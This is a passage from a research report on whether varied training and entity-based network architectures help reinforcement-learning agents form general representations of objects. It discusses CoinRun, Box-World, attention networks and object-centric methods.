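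## Does more variety in training make representations more general?

The Sokoban network trained on layouts too varied to memorise, and it developed planning rules that work on every square. Variety may therefore make representations more general, but which heuristics it rules out depends on the kind of variety the designer adds.

A designer could vary the three-key grid by generating more layouts of the same keys, adding keys in new colours, or letting each key's colour, position and place in the order vary independently. More layouts make levels harder to memorise. New colours make it harder for the agent to rely on a separate detector for each colour. Independent variation removes shortcuts such as "take the brightest key first". Level generators often vary only some of these, so the number of levels is a poor measure of variety.

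### More levels

The basic experiments on the number of training levels date from 2018 and 2019. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, the running and jumping game in which Langosco and colleagues later moved the coin. Cobbe's group trained PPO agents on fixed sets of levels from three games and tested them on new levels from the same generators.

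CoinRun has one coin at the right-hand end of each level. CoinRun-Platforms has several coins scattered over platforms, and the agent earns 1 point for each coin and 9 more for collecting them all. RandomMazes has one goal, and the agent sees only the squares around itself. The table gives the share of levels solved in CoinRun and RandomMazes, and the points earned in CoinRun-Platforms.

| Game | Training levels | Result on training levels | Result on new levels |
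|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| CoinRun | 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| CoinRun | 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| RandomMazes | 1,000 | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| RandomMazes | 16,000 | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| RandomMazes | 128,000 | 99.1% | 99.1% |

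Having several targets didn't stop agents from memorising. With 100 training levels, the agent in CoinRun-Platforms, which has several coins per level, kept 16% of its training score on new levels, compared with 67% in CoinRun, which has one. The number of coins may not be the cause of this difference, because CoinRun-Platforms is also harder and requires memory. RandomMazes has only one goal, yet agents needed more training levels to generalise there than in either of the other games.

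Training scores in CoinRun-Platforms fell as the number of levels rose from 100 to 1,600, and recovered with larger training sets. We would expect this if agents can memorise a small set of levels but struggle to memorise a larger one, and learn skills that carry over between levels when the set is very large. Cobbe and colleagues suggest something similar, and add that a large set contains a natural progression from easy levels to hard ones. In their later Procgen study, training scores rose with the number of levels in many games once the training set was large enough.

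The benefit of variety also depends on the network. The CoinRun results in the table come from a relatively deep convolutional network. A smaller one did equally well on new levels when both were trained on 100 levels (66.8%), but with an unlimited supply of training levels it reached only 90.0%, against 98.3% for the deeper network.

Random moves can also add variety to training without adding levels. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels, replacing some of the agents' moves with random ones during training improved results on new levels more than any of the standard methods against overfitting they tried. This is plausibly because random moves push the agent off its usual route, so a memorised sequence of actions stops working.

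All of these experiments test agents on levels from the generator they trained on, so the results can't show whether the agents rely on a pattern that every level shares, such as the coin's position in CoinRun or the order of the keys in Heist.

### Readable features in CoinRun

In a 2020 study of CoinRun, researchers examined whether the number of training levels is linked to what a network represents. They trained a convolutional network without memory for about 2 billion steps. In its third convolutional layer, they grouped channels that tended to be active together, and found features that responded to coins, enemies, buzzsaws and other objects. Another network, trained on only 100 levels, had features that mostly responded to irrelevant background objects. Its critic seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each level.

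This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which says that features a person can interpret tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training situations vary enough at that level. They reason that a feature has to be fairly general before a person can interpret it, and that training does little to favour general features when memorised ones earn the same reward.

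To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers then rated eight features from each network on whether they consistently picked out the same objects and affected the critic's prediction in a sensible way. The figures below are averaged over the networks, and the feature ratings are also averaged over both researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
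|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The trend is strong, but the ratings behind it are unreliable. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters weren't told how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess from the smoothness of the critic's predictions. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven.

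The researchers also tested whether the main network used one of these features, by editing its weights to try to stop the agent detecting buzzsaws. The share of levels the agent failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures barely changed, so the network did use the feature. But when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited agent must still have had some other way of detecting them.

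The kind of variety also mattered. CoinRun's generator varies where objects appear but uses a small set of images for them. The interpretable features were in the layer that locates objects, while earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorised colour patterns. This suggests that varied layouts can teach a network to find a familiar object anywhere without teaching it to recognise that object in a new colour. The Atari agents that failed after a colour change would fit this explanation.

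The hypothesis may still need refining. The researchers retrained the network with randomly generated pictures for the objects, but when they constructed images to activate a chosen channel, they still got only clouds of colour. They suspect that simple visual cues are enough to solve the game however varied its pictures are, so more visual variety would create little pressure to learn anything beyond those cues.

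### More kinds of object

In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) studied whether an agent can apply a familiar action to an object it has never practised that action on. Their agent moved through a simulated 3D room and followed short written instructions such as "find a pencil" or "lift a helicopter". It was trained by reinforcement learning and had a standard network with no special components for handling objects.

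In one experiment, the agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only about 30 of them. It then lifted the other 12 with nearly perfect accuracy. In another, it learned to lift about 30 objects but to put only 20 of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the other ten in the right place more than 90% of the time.

These results are good evidence that the agent hadn't learned a separate routine for each pairing of verb and object. They are weaker evidence about how it would handle new entities, because it had already learned to find every test object by name. Lifting also took much the same action for each object, since it hardly depends on shape in this simulation.

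The number of training objects had a large effect on how well the agent followed harder instructions, such as "find something that is not a box". The room held two objects, so guessing would be right half the time. Hill and colleagues trained the agent on the ordinary instruction for every object but on the negative instruction for only some, then tested the negative instruction on the rest.

| Objects in negative training instructions | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on other objects |
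|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

When trained on six objects, the agent did worse than chance, going to the object it should have avoided more than half the time. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other five training objects. Such a list gives the right answer throughout training but doesn't help with a new object. With 100 objects, separate lists become an inefficient way to solve the task, as the economy argument would predict.

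The set of 100 objects included furniture and appliances that were missing from the set of 40, and it left out many of the smaller set's objects, so the agent may have benefited from a wider range of objects as well as a larger number. Even with the larger set, it got about one in five unfamiliar cases wrong.

### What the agent sees of each object

The same set of objects can provide more or less variety depending on how the agent sees them. Hill and colleagues built a flat grid version of the putting task with ten objects. They trained the agent to put three of these objects on the bed and tested it on the other seven.

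| Version of the task | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the other seven objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view from above | 99% | 40% |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| 3D room, first-person view | 99% | 63% |

Centring the view on the agent accounted for most of the difference between the grid and the 3D room. The centred view also hid part of the grid, but accuracy was still 64% in a further experiment where the view was large enough to show everything. The benefit therefore seems to come from the change of viewpoint rather than from having to remember what was hidden. A centred view shows where objects are relative to the agent, an advantage that the Atari agents given screen coordinates lacked.

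Seeing an object repeatedly from different positions may help too. Hill and colleagues trained a classifier and an agent on the same colour and shape instructions, with nearly identical networks. The classifier saw one still image per instruction and chose left or right, while the agent walked up to the object. On new combinations of colour and shape, the classifier was right 80% of the time and the agent 100%. Getting closer to the objects also made them easier to identify, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing more views.

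Unlike most agents in this report, Hill and colleagues' agent received written instructions, but language probably isn't the main reason it did so well. They also trained an agent without instructions, in a grid containing four objects of one type and four of another. In each episode, one type was correct, and the agent had to find out which by trying one. It generalised to new combinations of colour and shape well above chance, and its performance dropped from training to test about as much as that of an agent with instructions. However, this task is much simpler than putting things on a bed.

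### Language-model agents on new tasks

Many agents now start from language models, which have already learned about thousands of objects from text. Reinforcement learning can still produce agents that perform poorly on tasks they weren't trained on. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The training chores involved moving an object, examining one under a light, cleaning one or heating one. The agent completed between 67.9% and 95.5% of these, depending on the type. Two types of chore were left out of training, and the agent completed 58.1% of those that involved cooling an object and 36.0% of those that involved moving two objects.

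In the two-object test, the agent would have moved both objects in about 46% of cases if it had handled each independently, even at its lowest success rate on the training chores. It did worse, which suggests that adding a second object created a separate difficulty. The agent may have learned a routine for one object that it couldn't easily repeat, or it may have run out of steps. A method that trains agents to explore and adapt raised the two figures to 81.0% and 50.2% with the same training chores, so task variety isn't the only thing that matters.

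Other recent results show a contrast between familiar and unfamiliar environments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents generalised well to tasks of different difficulty within their training environment. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), reinforcement learning on games unfamiliar to the language model, including Sokoban, slightly raised the success rate of its most likely attempt. But it lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed, so training seems to have narrowed the range of solutions the agent tried.

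These experiments changed the chores, the difficulty or the game, but not the objects within a familiar task, so they provide little evidence about entity representations. A more direct test would give every object in a known chore an invented name, so that the agent had to work out each object's role from what it does. Success would then be hard to attribute to what the language model had learned about fridges and sinks in pretraining.

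### Independent combinations

A few well-chosen combinations of training conditions can help an agent generalise more than thousands of extra levels can. Déletang and colleagues' agent learned to ignore the type of floor after training on just four combinations of floor and reward side.

Designers have to break every regularity that could support a shortcut, which can be harder than it looks. Suppose the three-key grid uses three orders in training: blue-green-red, green-red-blue and red-blue-green. Each colour comes first, second and third equally often, so colour no longer predicts a key's place. But an agent could read only the first key from the panel and then follow the cycle from blue to green to red and back to blue. It wouldn't need a memory, because it could tell where it is in the cycle from which keys are missing.

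This policy earns 3 points in every training level. In each of the other three orders, it collects the correct first key but then goes to the wrong second key and finishes with 1 point. It averages 2 points over all six orders. Only training that includes orders outside the cycle would reward the agent more for continuing to read the panel.

For variety to help, an agent also has to need the information that varies. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained agents to reach a hidden target in a small maze. A pink wall sometimes blocked a shortcut to the target. The wall was gone when the shortcut was open, so it was both a landmark and a sign of which route to take. Each agent trained with a fixed probability that the shortcut would be open.

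Early in training, agents that saw the pink wall more often had units that distinguished its presence from its absence more clearly. Later, the encoding became stronger in agents that used the wall to plan their route, regardless of how often they had seen it. By the end of training, agents that found the shortcut open in only 10% of episodes took it about half the time, while those that found it open in at least 30% nearly always took it. The link between using the wall and encoding it strongly is a correlation, and a clearer encoding might have helped agents discover the shortcut. Still, the result suggests that seeing something often is not enough for a network to build a strong representation of it.

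### One target after another

Many agents are trained on one target at a time, in separate stages. Brown and Young studied such agents in detail. In each stage, an agent trained for 3 million steps in mazes with one goal object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had only one stage, while others went on to a second, usually with a different goal.

They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of every agent on each of eight second goals, which gave 108 agents in total. They trained further agents with a distractor, an object that appeared in the maze but didn't affect the reward. The complete set has 298 agents. The paper reports 190 distinct training pipelines, but 190 is also the number of agents added to the original 108, so the figure may refer only to the additions.

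Each test maze contained two of 24 possible objects, some of which had a colour or shape that had never been a training goal. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the probability that the agent chooses $A$ is

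$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points gives a probability of about 76%, and equal scores give 50%. For each agent, the researchers fitted the 24 scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding pairs where the agent's preference was weaker than 10 percentage points.

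This rules out widespread circular preferences, such as choosing a cross over a ring, a ring over a diamond and a diamond over a cross. It doesn't show that the network represents objects on a scale of value, because an agent that always goes to the brightest object would also have perfectly consistent scores.

### Features that dominate and goals that persist

To see what drove the agents' choices, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a colour or a shape. Shape generally mattered more than colour, but this depended on the particular colour and shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black was the weakest colour, probably because the maze walls are also black.

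This result differs from the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which the agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The feature an agent prefers seems to depend on the pictures and the network, so neither result supports a general rule about reinforcement learning.

Agents also continued to value features of earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds after the second stage, though neither feature had helped it in that stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied on that feature more and learned less about the new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

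Training on more distinct features over time led agents to pursue a wider range of objects. But they could have simply learned to pursue more colours and shapes, without forming a more general representation of a goal object.

### One update of the model

Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. They call it latent policy gradients, because it simulates training on a few hidden variables instead of the 4.8 million weights of the real network. In the model, an object's value $v$ is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If the object is the only one in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches it is

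$$\Pi=\frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}}$$

The simulated agent improves $\Pi$ plus an uncertainty bonus of strength $\tau$, which keeps the agent from becoming completely reliable. The slope of this objective with respect to the value of the goal, $v$, is $(1-\tau v)\,\Pi(1-\Pi)$. Training therefore raises $v$ until it reaches $1/\tau$, where the slope is zero. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so $v$ stops rising at about 1.43.

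How the increase is divided depends on a table $K$ of similarities between features, which the researchers fitted to the agents' choices. Let $u$ be the list of feature values, and let $g$ be a list with a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for the rest. The model's update can then be written as

$$u_{\text{new}}=u+\frac{1/\tau-v}{g^{\top}Kg}\,Kg$$

When an agent trains on a red cross, red starts at −1.11 and cross at −0.27 in the fitted model, so the goal's value starts at −1.38 and has to rise by about 2.82. The entries in $K$ are 4.52 for red with itself, 8.88 for cross with itself and −0.41 for red with cross. Therefore $g^{\top}Kg = 4.52+8.88-2\times0.41 \approx 12.57$, and the fraction in the update is $2.82/12.57\approx0.224$.

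Red therefore rises by $0.224\times(4.52-0.41)\approx0.92$, and cross by $0.224\times(8.88-0.41)\approx1.90$. Cross gains about twice as much as red because the model treats it as the more noticeable feature. Applying the same update to other training histories gives these values:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.11 | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| Red cross | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
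| Red diamond | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 |

The agent that starts with the red diamond already assigns value to red when it encounters the red cross. The red cross's value has only about half as far to rise, so the agent learns less about crosses. The diamond keeps most of its value although it is no longer useful. Reversing the order leaves cross with a value of 1.30 instead of 0.28, which matches the order effects in the real agents.

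The difference would appear with an object that neither agent had trained on. When a blue cross is alone in a maze, the model predicts that the agent trained only on the red cross reaches it in about 64% of episodes, compared with 31% for the agent that trained on the red diamond first.

Brown and Young compared their model with alternatives by measuring how far each model's predicted probabilities were from the agents' actual choices. This measure, the loss, would be zero for a perfect match.

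| How the preferences are predicted | Loss |
|---|---|
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| From the last training stage only | 0.204 |
| From both stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| From both stages in order (the full model) | 0.151 |
| One value per feature, fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |
| One value per object, fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The earlier stage matters, since ignoring it makes the predictions much worse. Its order matters much less on average, but has a large effect when two goals share a feature. A version of the model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages fairly well, so the model does more than summarise the data it was fitted to.

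The study used one type of network, one kind of maze and one random starting point per training history. It trained agents on sequences of single targets and never rewarded them for handling several targets in the same maze. An agent that had to choose between a red cross and a blue ring throughout training might learn something quite different.

### Features and entities

The model predicts preferences well by adding a value for an object's colour to a value for its shape, so it is unclear whether the agents represent entities at all. It achieves about 88% of the reduction in loss achieved by a version that gives each object its own value. The remaining 12% might reflect particular combinations of colour and shape that an agent likes or dislikes. But the per-object version has more than twice as many parameters, so some of its advantage could come from fitting noise.

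A code for features can still be fairly general. If a network has one map of where red things are and another of where crosses are, adding the maps gives a high value at the red cross wherever it appears. The same maps would also work for a blue cross or a red ring that the agent had never seen. We would therefore expect an agent with separate feature maps to succeed on new combinations of colour and shape, as in Hill and colleagues' experiments, even without a code for whole objects.

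Adding features fails when the value of an object depends on the combination. Suppose an agent earns a reward for red crosses and blue rings, and a penalty for red rings and blue crosses. Write $r$, $b$, $c$ and $o$ for the values of red, blue, cross and ring. The agent would need

$$r+c>0,\qquad b+o>0,\qquad r+o<0,\qquad b+c<0$$

The first two expressions and the last two both sum to $r+b+c+o$, but the first sum must be positive and the second negative. No feature values can satisfy both conditions, so an agent that learned this task would have to combine colour and shape at each object.

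That would show that the network can bind features together, but the resulting representation might be less general. A network could pass by learning four separate detectors, one for each combination, which wouldn't help it recognise a green diamond. A general entity representation has to keep the features reusable and record which ones belong to the same object.

It also has to allow for objects that look the same but have different roles, such as the keys in the maze and in the inventory in Keys and Chests. A designer could test this by putting two red crosses in a maze and rewarding the agent for visiting each one once. An agent that relied only on feature values would value a visited cross as much as an unvisited one. Brown and Young's network has no memory, so it couldn't tell them apart unless the image marked the visited one, but a network with memory could.

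## Does the network have to be built around entities?

An agent that values colours and shapes separately may have no way to record that a particular cross is both red and already visited. Some researchers think the designer should provide one by giving every entity its own vector, a list of numbers that describes it. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) suggested that large networks tend to overfit their training data and fail to learn an abstract understanding of the task. They proposed building in a mechanism for comparing entities.

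The opposing view is that enough varied training will produce whatever representation a task needs, and that a designer who fixes the structure in advance may choose the wrong one. The Sokoban agents support this view, since they learned to plan for several boxes without built-in entities. The dispute is therefore mainly about how reliably training alone produces such representations and how much built-in structure adds.

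### One set of weights for every entity

A network built around entities works in three steps:

1. The scene becomes a set of vectors, with one for each entity or one for each region of the image.
2. The network processes every vector with the same weights.
3. It combines the results, by summing them or by a method called attention, and turns the combination into an action.

*Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control* writes the summing version as

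$$\pi=\rho\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(y_i)\right)$$

Here $y_i$ contains the agent's own state, the state of entity $i$ and the goal for that entity. Both $\phi$ and $\rho$ are small networks, and $\phi$ is the same for every entity.

Suppose the agent is in the centre of the three-key grid and the panel shows green. Relative to the agent, the blue key is at (−2, 0), the green key at (1, 2) and the red key at (0, −1), where the first number counts squares to the right and the second counts squares up. Let $\phi$ output a key's position if its colour matches the panel, and (0, 0) if it doesn't. The sum is

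$$(0,0)+(1,2)+(0,0)=(1,2)$$

and $\rho$ sends the agent up or right. Listing the red key first gives the same sum, because the order of addition doesn't matter. (Exchanging two keys' places on the grid is a different change, which alters the vectors themselves.) A fourth key just adds another term to the sum, and the network needs no new weights for it.

An ordinary network that receives the keys as one long list has separate weights for each place in the list, so it has to learn what to do about a green key in first place and again in third place. It also has no place for a fourth key unless the designer reserves one and fills it with zeros during training. Training on zeros doesn't change the weights for that place, so the network would process a real fourth key with their initial values.

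Attention lets entities exchange information before the network combines them. The network uses three sets of weights to turn each entity's vector into a query $q$, an address $k$ and a value $v$. (Researchers call the address a "key", which would be confusing here.) The result for entity $i$ is a weighted average of all the values:

$$a_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_{ij}v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}e^{\,q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}}$$

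where $d$ is the length of each address. The weight $w_{ij}$ is large when entity $i$'s query matches entity $j$'s address.

Suppose the agent has its own vector, and its query gives the exponents 0, 2 and 0 for the blue, green and red keys. The weights are then about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. If the values are the keys' positions, their weighted average is about (0.57, 1.47), which still points up and to the right. Reordering the keys moves each weight along with its value, so the average doesn't change.

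A fourth key with an exponent of 0 fits into the same formula, but it lowers the weight on the green key to 0.71. With twenty unwanted keys, the weight would fall to 0.27. Attention can accept any number of entities, but the agent may still fail when there are many if it only learned in training to tell the target apart from two others.

### Keys and locks in Box-World

Zambaldi and colleagues tested attention on Box-World, a room of 12 by 12 pixels with scattered keys and locked boxes. A key is one coloured pixel. A box is two pixels, one showing the colour of its lock and the other its contents, usually another key. The agent has to open a chain of boxes in the right order to reach a gem in the last one. Each key works only once, and opening a box outside this chain makes the level unsolvable.

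The agent received only the image. Two convolutional layers produced a vector for each cell, and the network added the cell's coordinates and treated every cell, including empty ones, as an entity. Like attention, convolutional layers use the same weights everywhere, but each one combines only neighbouring cells, while attention can relate a key to a lock on the other side of the room in a single step. The comparison agent used more convolutional layers instead of attention.

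Training levels had chains of one to four boxes. The researchers then tested the agents on longer chains, and on key-lock pairs that had appeared in training only on false trails.

| Levels | Solved with attention | Solved without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | over 98% | under 75% |
| Chain of 6 boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| Chain of 8 or 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| Pairs never needed in training | 97% | 13% |

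During training, using any of the pairs from the unfamiliar-pairs test always led to a dead end, so an agent could have earned full reward by memorising which pairs to avoid. That agent would fail the test, whereas one that traced the chain back from the gem would pass. The 97% result is therefore good evidence that the agent had not just memorised a list of pairs. However, the comparison agent had not mastered the training levels, so the sharp drop in its performance reflects weak learning as well as weak generalisation.

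Zambaldi and colleagues also found that, in one part of the network, most of the attention weight from each key went to the locks it could open. This could have been simple colour matching, so they repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes in place of colours and found the same pattern. Like the importance maps in Pong, attention weights show which parts of the scene the network combines, but not what it does with the result.

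Attention gave a much smaller advantage in the strategy game StarCraft II. On six of seven short scenarios, the agent without attention scored no more than 5% below the agent with it. These scenarios also contain many units, so a task with several entities doesn't necessarily require attention. Box-World may depend on attention more because one wrong match between distant objects ruins the level.

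### From three cubes to six

*Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control* trained policies for a simulated robot arm that pushes cubes to target positions and flips switches. Training used three cubes or three switches, and testing used one to six. The paper compared networks that used summing or attention with an ordinary network, and with a hand-written procedure that used separately trained skills to complete one cube or switch at a time.

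The ordinary network never learned to move three cubes, so its failure with six is weak evidence about whether it generalises. The switches are a fairer test, because the ordinary network did learn to flip three. It did fairly well with fewer switches but failed completely with more than three. The summing and attention networks matched or beat the hand-written procedure in most of the tests, and did much better than it with six switches. The attention network did poorly with a single cube or switch, possibly because it had always had several entities to relate during training.

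The researchers prove that restricting the agent to order-independent policies doesn't lower the best performance it can reach in these tasks. They start by estimating the value of every action as zero, which doesn't depend on the order of the entities. Each improvement to the estimate uses only the rewards and the effects of actions, which don't depend on the order either. The final values and the best policy are therefore also order-independent.

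Most of these tests let the cubes pass through one another, so the policy could handle each cube separately. In a test with three cubes that could collide, attention did much better than summing. This makes sense because the summing network processes each cube without information about the others and leaves all the interactions to $\rho$.

In a harder test, policies had to combine skills. The researchers trained each policy to push two cubes and, in other episodes, to stack one cube on another. They then tested whether it could push one cube into place and stack the second on top. According to an earlier version of the paper, the network with attention succeeded in 60% of attempts. The ordinary network succeeded in 5%, although it averaged over 35% on the two training tasks.

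These policies received each cube's exact position, already paired with that cube's goal. On the three-key grid, this would be like labelling each key with its place in the order. The input therefore already specified which entity had which role, and working that out is a large part of what a general entity representation has to do.

### Computer networks of new sizes

*Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to defending a simulated computer network. An attacker tries to take over the machines, and at each step the agent can restore one machine or make it less vulnerable. The score adds up the share of uncompromised machines at each of 100 steps, so the maximum is 100.

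On a single fixed computer network, an ordinary policy did nearly as well as one with attention. When every episode used a new random computer network, the ordinary policy struggled to learn. The input slot for "machine 7" described a different machine each time, so the policy had to learn the same response separately for every slot. The two policies also used different software and learning rates, so the difference in architecture may not explain the whole gap.

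The researchers then tested the attention policies on 1,000 random networks of each size.

| Machines in training | Score with 10 machines | Score with 20 machines | Score with 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| 20 | 93.8 | 96.2 | 95.5 |
| 40 | 92.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |

Policies trained on one size generally did about as well on another size as policies trained on that size. The clearest exception is the policy trained on 20 machines and tested on 40. Its score is only two points lower than that of the policy trained on 40, but this difference means an average of 1.8 compromised machines instead of 1.0.

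There may be a second exception. According to the paper's text, the policy trained on 40 machines is slightly steadier on small networks than the one trained on 10, but in its table the 40-machine policy has a standard deviation of 7.7 and a worst score of 16.1. About ten failures that bad in 1,000 networks would explain both the wide spread and the lower average. If the table is right, a policy that looks reliable from its average score sometimes loses almost the whole network.

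The task may also have needed only a simple rule. In most of these tests, the average number of compromised machines was one or fewer, roughly what we would expect from a policy that restores any compromised machine as soon as it can. That rule works for any number of machines. A network with attention has to learn it only once, but the network's success here is weak evidence of how it would perform on tasks where entities have different roles.

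### Finding the entities in pixels

In the cube and cyber-defence experiments, the researchers supplied the entities. More recent work has tried to keep the benefits when the agent receives images as input.

The simplest approach is to hide everything except the objects. Blüml and colleagues' method, Object-Centric Attention via Masking (OCCAM), draws a box around each object, blanks out the rest of the image and passes the result to an ordinary convolutional network. The network isn't built around entities and, despite the method's name, doesn't use the attention formula above. Only the agents that received masked images still won the altered Pong on average.

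Results from other games depend heavily on what the designer counts as an object. In Riverraid, the player flies along a river, which the masks removed from the image. Blüml and colleagues then tested the agents on a version with a straight river.

| What the agent receives | Ms. Pac-Man | Riverraid | Riverraid, straight river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grey image | 3,174 | 7,849 | 6,689 |
| Objects with their appearance | 5,880 | 7,939 | 2,904 |
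| A plain white box for each object | 4,833 | 8,077 | 2,705 |
| A separate grid for each object type | 7,188 | 7,954 | 2,932 |

Removing the background helped in Ms. Pac-Man, even though this also removed the maze. In Riverraid, it made no difference until the river changed. The agent that saw the ordinary image then kept 85% of its score, while the masked agents kept about a third. Blüml and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn the river's course by playing. If so, the masks encouraged a memorised heuristic, because an agent that can't see the river banks has to remember where they are.

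Across 12 games, the masks made agents more robust to changes in colour and appearance, but changes to the game's rules still caused large drops in performance. The object boxes came from a separate tool, so the agents never had to learn what counts as an object.

Other systems use pretrained vision models. *SegDAC* (2025) uses them to divide a robot's camera image into objects, then feeds one vector per object into a network with attention. In the hardest settings of a test of visual changes, it improved on earlier methods by up to 88%, and it needed no more experience than a standard pixel-based method. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, also found that an object-based method worked better in complex scenes than methods that represent the whole image at once. Their robots learned by imitating demonstrations,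 so the result supports using object vectors but doesn't show what robots would learn from reward alone.

A system that has to discover objects itself can represent them well and still act badly. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a scene as a set of particles, each with a position, size and appearance. The model learned from seven of the nine combinations of three shapes and three colours. On the other two, its reconstructions were closer to the real images than those of DreamerV3, a leading model that uses one code for the whole scene. On a measure of visual difference, the particle model's error was 0.064 and DreamerV3's was 0.096.

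Yet when the researchers trained policies to lift a cube, those using the particles did worse than DreamerV3. They learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp and lift it. The cube's code began to change as the robot's arm approached, before the arm touched it. The researchers suspect that this disrupted the policy, though they had only two training runs of each type and didn't test the explanation by correcting the codes. A general entity representation has to keep its meaning across contexts, and this one seems to have lost its meaning as the arm approached. The lifting task also involved only one cube, so it didn't test whether policies would handle the new combinations.

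### Structure can help or hurt

An agent given a perfect list of objects doesn't necessarily outperform one trained on pixels. Derstroff and colleagues compared agents on 13 Atari games, with scores scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is about human level. An ordinary convolutional network trained on pixels scored 0.69. The agents in the table received a list of objects instead.

| Network | Positions on the screen | Positions relative to the player |
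|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Network with attention | 0.54 | 1.10 |

With screen positions, the network with attention did worst, although it was built around entities and didn't have to find them. It did best once Derstroff and colleagues subtracted the player's position and velocity from every object's. Attention and relative positions worked much better together than either did alone. This agent lost only 4% of its score on altered versions of the games. However, the robustness tests focused on changes such as shifted screens and moved platforms, which relative positions are designed to cancel out, so the figure is less informative about how the agent handles changes to an entity's role.

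The benefit also depends on choosing the right reference point. Derstroff and colleagues used the player in Atari and the ball in a table-football simulation. In a game of tag, they found gains only when the reference point was an object that mattered to the agent's decisions. The designer therefore supplied both a list of entities and a judgement about which one mattered most.

These results partly support the view that built-in structure can hinder a network, but they don't show that training alone is enough. Experiments outside reinforcement learning suggest that larger models and more training data may not be enough. *COGITAO* (2025) tested other researchers' suggestion that larger models handle new combinations better. It found no significant improvement on a set of visual puzzles as models grew from 1 million to 25 million weights, each trained on 100,000 examples. Even the largest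 of these models is small, so the result doesn't rule out an improvement in much larger models.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that the accuracy of image models fell by 27% to 95% on combinations of properties that were absent from their training data. Training on more examples of the same combinations didn't solve the problem, but training on a wider range of combinations helped. This matches the results on training variety in reinforcement learning. It supports a modest version of the opposing view, in which the right variety of experience, rather than more of the same, can replace some built-in structure.

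The comparisons that favour structure have a similar limit. The cyber-defence experiment shows which kind of network learned more from 10 million steps of training, but not what the ordinary network would have learned from a hundred times as many.

### New counts and new kinds

Most of these successes involve more entities of a familiar kind, such as a fifth cube, or 40 machines in a network instead of 10. Symes Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this limit, expecting their approach to generalise if the new network "contains entities of familiar types". Haramati and colleagues' agents went from 3 objects to more than 10 using pixels and also handled goals that require moving objects in a certain order, but the harder tasks were still similar to the training tasks.

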